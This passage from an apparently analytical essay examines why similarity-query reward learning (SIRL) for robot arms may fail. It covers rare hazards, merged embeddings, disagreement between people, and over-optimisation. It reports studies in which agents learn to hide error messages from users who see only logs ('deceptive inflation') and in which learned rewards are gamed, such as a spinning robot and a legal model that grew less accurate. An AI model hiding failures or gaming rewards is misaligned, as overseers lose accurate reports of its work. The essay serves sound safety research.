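The largest collections of odd-one-out answers, such as THINGS, give a sense of how large these problems are. *VICE* estimates that disagreement between people limits any model's accuracy to 67 per cent. If the disagreement is spread evenly over the questions, two people agree about 50 per cent of the time. If people are unanimous on some questions and divided on the rest, they could agree up to 67 per cent of the time. Two people answering at random would agree 33 per cent of the time.

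*VICE*'s own embedding came within three points of the cap, achieving about nine tenths of the possible improvement over guessing. So a fixed embedding can capture most of what is predictable in people's answers, despite the effects above. This is probably the best evidence for SIRL's assumption. But random everyday objects often belong to obviously different categories. Trips with a mug differ only in degree on the same few features, so shifts of attention could matter more for them.

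The 67 per cent ceiling also doesn't show why people disagree. Each person may answer inconsistently, or different people may consistently notice different things. Pooling answers works well if the problem is inconsistency, since the errors tend to cancel out, but if people notice different things, it blends their points of view into one that may suit nobody. Asking each person some of the same questions twice would help to distinguish these explanations, but Bobu and colleagues don't report doing so.

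### Would better questions or better models help?

One remedy is to learn a separate distance for each respect. All the distances can share one network, with a different set of weights for each respect $c$:

$$d_c(\xi_1, \xi_2) = \sum_k m_{c,k} \big(\phi_k(\xi_1) - \phi_k(\xi_2)\big)^2$$

The sum runs over the numbers in the representation, and $m_{c,k}$ is the weight of the $k$th number for that respect. Suppose the two numbers are height and distance from the laptop. Only height counts if the weights are 1 and 0, and only distance from the laptop counts if they are 0 and 1. Trip B can then be identical to A in one respect and to C in the other without contradiction. This approach would also make the representation easier to interpret, because rotating the layout would change these separate distances.

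The simplest way to collect the answers is to name the respect in the question, as in Tversky's example "How similar are English and French with respect to sound?" But this requires a list of features, which similarity queries were meant to make unnecessary. It also divides the data, so 100 answers split evenly among four respects leave 25 for each. Alternatively, the model could treat the respect as unknown and infer it from each answer. This requires no list, but a model that can assign a different respect to each answer can also explain a careless mistake as a change of respect.

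Another remedy is to show trips that differ in only one feature, so people have nothing to trade off. Bobu and colleagues suggest building the queries from the robot's current estimate of which features matter, and improving that estimate as answers come in. But the estimate may be poor early on, and changing one of its numbers may alter several real features at once.

Forced choices can also make the representation learn a feature it should ignore. Suppose three trips differ only in how far to the left or right of the laptop they pass, which the owner doesn't care about. She still has to pick a pair, and she will probably pick the two on the same side. The triplet loss then pushes the third trip away from them, even though the difference doesn't matter to her. Allowing her to answer "equally alike" would avoid this. So would a query in which one pair of trips matches in side and another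 in height, because an owner who cares about only one of these can easily choose.

Answer times varied from one triple to another in the user study, and Bobu and colleagues propose treating them as a measure of confidence. Training could give slow answers less weight, or reduce the margin $\alpha$ for them, since a hard choice suggests that two of the distances are nearly equal.

Response times would need careful handling, because a slow answer may only mean that someone replayed a motion or rotated the view, and a fast one may be a careless click. Some people are also slower than others, so the robot should compare each response time with that person's usual speed. Medin and colleagues also point out that people notice simple attributes sooner than relations between things. If the robot trusts quick answers most, it may learn that the mug's height matters but miss that the owner wants it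 to slow down when someone is near.

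## Where should the approach be expected to fail?

Even if people answer sincerely and would repeat their answers, the robot can learn the wrong reward, because the answers cover only the trajectories it showed them and the representation keeps only part of what each trajectory contains. Researchers have demonstrated several of the resulting failures in systems that learn from preferences, but most of the evidence for similarity queries is indirect.

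### Hazards too rare to appear in the queries

SIRL draws its triples at random. Suppose one trajectory in 1,000 contains a hazard, such as the arm knocking over a glass. The chance that a random triple includes at least one of these trajectories is

$$1 - 0.999^3 \approx 0.003$$

or about 3 in 1,000. Someone who answers 100 queries has a 74 per cent chance of never seeing the hazard. A pool of 1,000 queries, as in SIRL's user study, would show it about three times, with a 5 per cent chance of not showing it at all.

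The robot learns little even from those three answers. The owner picks the two safe trips as most alike, and training pushes the third away from them. But the third trip also differs from the others in its route, height and speed, and the network can use any of these differences to separate it. A triple with two hazardous trips would be more informative, because she could pair them for the one thing they share. Only about 3 random triples in a million contain two hazardous trips.

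Testing the network on new random triples would not reveal that it ignores the hazard, since it can still answer 99.7 per cent of them correctly. Later preferences are unlikely to help either. If the robot draws pairs at random, there is an 87 per cent chance that none of 70 preferences will include the hazard. Ordinary preference-based learning has the same weakness, but it can learn from a hazardous pair if one is drawn.

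These problems all result from random sampling, so a designer could sample differently. If a fifth of the pool is hazardous trips, almost half of all triples will include at least one, and nearly 10 per cent will include exactly two. But the designer must then know what the hazards are, and it may be simpler to handle a known hazard with a hand-written feature or a rule that stops the arm. For hazards that nobody has listed, the robot could ask about motions that its own planner proposes. QDHF, the search method described earlier, did better when it spread its questions over several rounds in this way, although its tests did not involve hazards.

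### When two behaviours share one embedding

If the representation gives two trips exactly the same numbers, they receive the same reward under every reward function built on it:

$$\phi(\xi_1) = \phi(\xi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R(\phi(\xi_1)) = R(\phi(\xi_2))$$

The Bradley–Terry model then predicts a 50 per cent chance of either choice, and no amount of preference data can change this while the representation is frozen.

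This can happen without a single wrong answer. The screen may show the path of the arm but not how hard it puts the mug down. Or the owner may see that one trip passes over a power strip and not think of what a spill would do there. In both cases she says the two trips are alike, and training pulls them together. (A feature that she does notice, but gives little weight, may survive at a small scale.)

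Learning a reward from preferences can fail when a relevant feature is missing. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to feed a person with a spoon, using a reward learned from computed preferences. When the reward network could observe everything that mattered, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. When the network could not observe the food, the success rate fell to 4 per cent, because the arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99 per cent of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward from preferences, not to perform the task. A frozen representation that discards a relevant feature should cause the same problem as leaving it out of the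 input, as this experiment did.

One possible fix is to unfreeze the representation while learning from preferences. SIRL did better with it frozen, but the simulated people in that test cared about the same four features in both stages. So the test didn't include a feature that the similarity answers had missed, which is when unfreezing should help most. The network's earlier layers may also still distinguish trips that its six output numbers do not, and unfreezing could recover those distinctions. But if several people share the representation, each would need a separate copy, or one person's preferences would change everyone's rewards.

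Another reply is to give the reward a second input that bypasses the representation:

$$\text{reward} = R_\theta(\phi(\xi)) + g(\xi)$$

Here $g$ works directly on the raw trajectory, so the approach again needs the large amounts of varied data that Bobu, Peng and colleagues describe. With 2,037 numbers per trajectory, even a weighted sum can usually fit 70 preferences perfectly, including patterns that occur only by chance. A strong penalty on $g$ would prevent this, but it would also stop $g$ from correcting much.

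The second input may be more useful for detecting missing features. Suppose the owner makes the same kind of choice in ten comparisons that the frozen model rates as 50–50. The probability of ten matching choices by chance is about 0.2 per cent, so the robot has good reason to think a feature is missing and to ask about those trips again.

Combining several types of feedback helps only if the new feedback can change the representation. A robot that interprets demonstrations or corrections through the same frozen representation will still miss the differences that representation doesn't capture.

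### When the judge sees only part of what happened

People who judge a robot or a piece of software often see a video or a log, and not everything that took place. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this does to learning from preferences. They assume that the person forms a belief about what happened from what she observed, and judges the average reward under that belief. The robot, which assumes that she saw everything, therefore learns

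$$R_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B(\xi' \mid o)\, R(\xi')$$

where $o$ is what she observes when $\xi$ happens, and $B(\xi' \mid o)$ is how likely she then thinks it is that $\xi'$ happened.

One of their examples is a software agent that installs a program and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a hidden failure −6, and doing nothing 0. An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it hid a failure. If the user sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, she values it at −0.6.

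| What the agent does | True average reward | Average reward as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

An agent trained on her preferences learns to hide errors. To prevent this, she would have to believe that more than 83 per cent of empty logs come from hidden failures.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a sceptical user assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call hiding the errors "deceptive inflation" and producing the unwanted log "overjustification". They prove that when each situation always produces the same observation, and the best behaviour under the true reward is not optimal for the learned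 one, an agent that is optimal for the learned reward must show at least one of the two.

Modelling what the person believes can help. Lang and colleagues simulated the two examples with two settings each. Ordinary preference learning led to the wrong behaviour in all four cases. A version that knew the user's exact beliefs found the right behaviour in three, although they attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, several reward functions predicted the same answers, so even unlimited comparisons could not have identified the true one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea further but acknowledges that nobody can model these beliefs precisely, because there is no explicit list of the features that people use.

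Nobody in these studies answered similarity queries, but a run in which the agent hid a failure and a run in which it did nothing leave the same log. It seems clear that a careful judge would call them similar, and that training would then give them the same representation. Someone with full access to the system may later see the difference, but a robot with a frozen representation cannot learn it from her preferences.

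It therefore makes sense to put the most effort into what people can see when they judge similarity, for instance by showing contact forces as well as paths. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few judgments based on full information with many that take less effort to collect. The full-information judgments could include pairs of runs that looked identical in the less detailed version.

### What a planner finds

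Bobu and colleagues did not use SIRL's rewards to plan any motions, so their tests can't show what happens when a planner finds trajectories unlike any in the queries. Tien and colleagues let robots optimise rewards learned from 52,326 computed preferences per task.

| Task | Accuracy on new preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
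| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the first task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Faster movement was associated with slightly higher reward in the training data, and the robot increased its reward by moving at speeds the data did not contain. Spinning scored 45 under the learned reward, while reaching properly scored 3. In the second task, nearly all the training trips approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance, which becomes negative behind the head, so the robot could raise its score by moving the spoon past the mouth.

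Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching, and supplying a ready-made feature for a successful scratch greatly improved scratching. This is somewhat encouraging for SIRL, because a good representation should both leave out irrelevant inputs and supply useful features. But removing irrelevant inputs did not fix feeding, because the distance to the mouth does matter and the network had learned the wrong rule for using it. A reward fitted to 70 preferences could easily make the same kind of mistake. SIRL also adds a second source of error, since its network may place an unfamiliar motion close to a good one.

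Research on language models has found the same pattern, and some of it measures how much optimisation the data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a system that learns from $M$ comparisons and may move a limited distance $K$ from its original behaviour, where $K$ is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

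$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, the limit set by the data rises by only 38 per cent, from 3.9σ to 5.4σ, when the number of comparisons grows from 1,000 to a million.

Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, with a large reward model in place of people. The best true reward grew about as the formula predicts, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest networks. Aouad and colleagues advise letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, because optimising harder than that risks lowering the true reward.

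For 70 preferences and $p = 1$, the logarithm is 4.9, which corresponds to picking the best of about 380 random options. A motion planner can search much harder than that. The comparison is only a rough warning, because the proof treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated. With a good representation, the robot can learn about many similar trajectories from one preference, so it could safely optimise further.

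Errors in a learned reward are dangerous when they favour particular behaviours, even rare ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a system that produces a bad output only 2 per cent of the time, but a flawed reward gives that output the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a learned reward that is too high by the same amount everywhere, which does no harm because it still ranks everything correctly.

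In that example, optimisation multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. If the bad output scores 0.1 more than a good one that is initially 24.5 times as common, optimisation with $\lambda = 0.02$ makes the bad output about six times as common as the good one. In the same way, a hazard that appeared in hardly any queries could become the robot's usual behaviour.

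*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. The model's proxy reward, the score that training maximised, rose while its accuracy on 320 new questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

All this evidence comes from preferences or other reward signals, not similarity queries. But SIRL uses preferences in its second stage, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid the same problems.

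Several remedies have had limited success. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the robot for leaving the range of its training data, but the robot did even worse because it learned to exploit the penalty too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends uncertainty estimates, which often come from training several reward models and checking where they disagree. For SIRL, training several rewards on one frozen representation would not be enough, because they would all rate two trips as equal if the representation merges them. The robot would also need several representations, and even these could all miss the same distinctions if they learned from the same answers.

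The robot can also collect new feedback on the behaviour it has learned. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites an analysis in which repeated retraining slowed over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each time. For a robot arm, the most promising option is probably to plan cautiously, show people the planned motions, and ask both similarity and preference queries about those motions before optimising further.

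### One representation for people who notice different things

A shared representation should contain every feature that any of its users needs, but when people's answers are pooled, a feature's influence depends on how many of them notice it. SIRL's user study could not reveal this problem because the researchers told all ten participants about the same two features.

Sincere and consistent people can disagree a great deal. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person answered 36 questions twice, and the two answers matched 88 per cent of the time. If everyone had shared one concept and made only occasional slips, two people would also have agreed 88 per cent of the time. Marti and colleagues report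 that different people agreed 50 per cent of the time.

The second figure needs caution because the measure is probably not a simple rate of agreement. The paper reports averages as low as 33 per cent for some concepts, but two random people choosing between two answers should agree at least about half the time. People may also have remembered their first answers, which would inflate the 88 per cent. The clustering analysis is separate evidence that people's concepts differ, since it found 5 to 13 distinct versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician among about 100 people. The study used words rather than robot motions, but its results make it harder to treat disagreement between people as random error that averages out.

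A feature that only a minority cares about can still show up in pooled answers. Suppose one owner in ten cares how close the arm comes to a bowl, and the robot shows triples in which the three pairs are equally similar in every other way. Nine owners choose a pair at random, and the tenth always chooses by the bowl. The pair she chooses then gets 40 per cent of the answers instead of 33 per cent. It takes about 200 such answers to detect that difference with reasonable confidence, and random triples are rarely so closely tied.

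Participants in the study by Marti and colleagues also overestimated how many others would agree with them. A designer who tests a representation on a few coworkers may make the same mistake.

Training a separate representation for each group of like-minded people would avoid the blending but divide the data. Splitting 1,000 answers among ten equal groups would give each group 100, and with 100 answers in the robot arm simulation, SIRL did no better than an untrained network. It may be more practical to share one network and learn separate weights for each person or group, much as in the earlier proposal for separate respects. This works only if the representation has enough numbers to hold features only a few people notice.

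### Features that start to matter later

Bobu and colleagues intend similarity queries for people who already know their robot and have a range of everyday tasks in mind. These people's answers can reflect everything they care about now, but not what they will care about next year. Suppose the mug's owner later has a baby and puts a cot in the kitchen. Two trips she used to call alike may now differ in whether hot coffee passes over the cot.

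The robot's input may not include the cot. SIRL's simulated arm receives a position and a rotation matrix for each object, so one more object would add 12 numbers to each state and 252 to each trajectory, and the existing network has no inputs for them.

If the robot receives the new information, retraining on old and new answers together may work poorly. With 1,000 old answers and 50 new ones, more than 95 per cent of the data comes from a time when the corner was empty. The old answers were right when she gave them, but training on some of them now teaches the robot to ignore a difference that matters.

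The owner could teach the new feature separately, for instance with feature traces, and the robot could add distance from the cot to the embedding as a seventh number. Existing rewards would still work, which is convenient but risky, because none of them would take the cot into account. Everyone who shares the kitchen would have to give new preferences, or the designer would have to assume that nobody wants hot coffee above a baby.

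This is an argument and not an experimental finding. SIRL's tests used the same features from start to finish.

### Behaviours too long to compare

Similarity queries take much longer to answer when they compare the work of software agents instead of short robot arm motions. A person can watch three arm motions in under a minute, but a software agent may work for hours and leave a log of thousands of lines. If each log takes ten minutes to read, a query comparing three logs takes half an hour, and 1,000 queries take 500 hours. By the third log, the reader may also have forgotten details of the first. SIRL's fixed-length input is another obstacle, although Bobu and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network could remove it.

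There does not seem to be a published test of human similarity queries on language-model agents. Researchers do compare the behaviour of such agents, but they compute the similarity instead of asking people:

- *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes each run of a programming agent by 12 features, such as how much it tests its code and how often it repeats itself.
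- *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) uses one measure for how agents phrase their replies and another for how they choose and combine tools.
- Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, place 100 language models on a map according to how likely each would be to take the actions in a shared set of recorded runs.
- *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a representation to predict whether a run will succeed or fail, and stops runs that are likely to fail.

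These methods can handle far more data than people can read, but a designer has decided what counts as similar. The first measure might rate a run that deletes a user's files as similar to one that gives a harmless wrong answer. The last method sorts runs by how close they are to a typical success or a typical failure, so it can work without distinguishing between kinds of failure.

A language model could instead shorten the logs before anyone compares them. In *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 summarises long solutions to mathematics problems and then rates how similar the summaries are. It is instructed to consider only the high-level strategy, which suits that study. The same instructions could hide a single damaging command in the logs of an agent with access to someone's files. People who judge from summaries see only part of what happened, so the problems that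 Lang and colleagues describe also apply to them.

People could also compare short segments, such as what two agents did after the same error message. This would make the queries manageable, and the segments could come from moments when an agent is about to do something it cannot undo. But these comparisons would miss harm that depends on steps far apart, as when an agent copies a password into a file early on and publishes the file an hour later.
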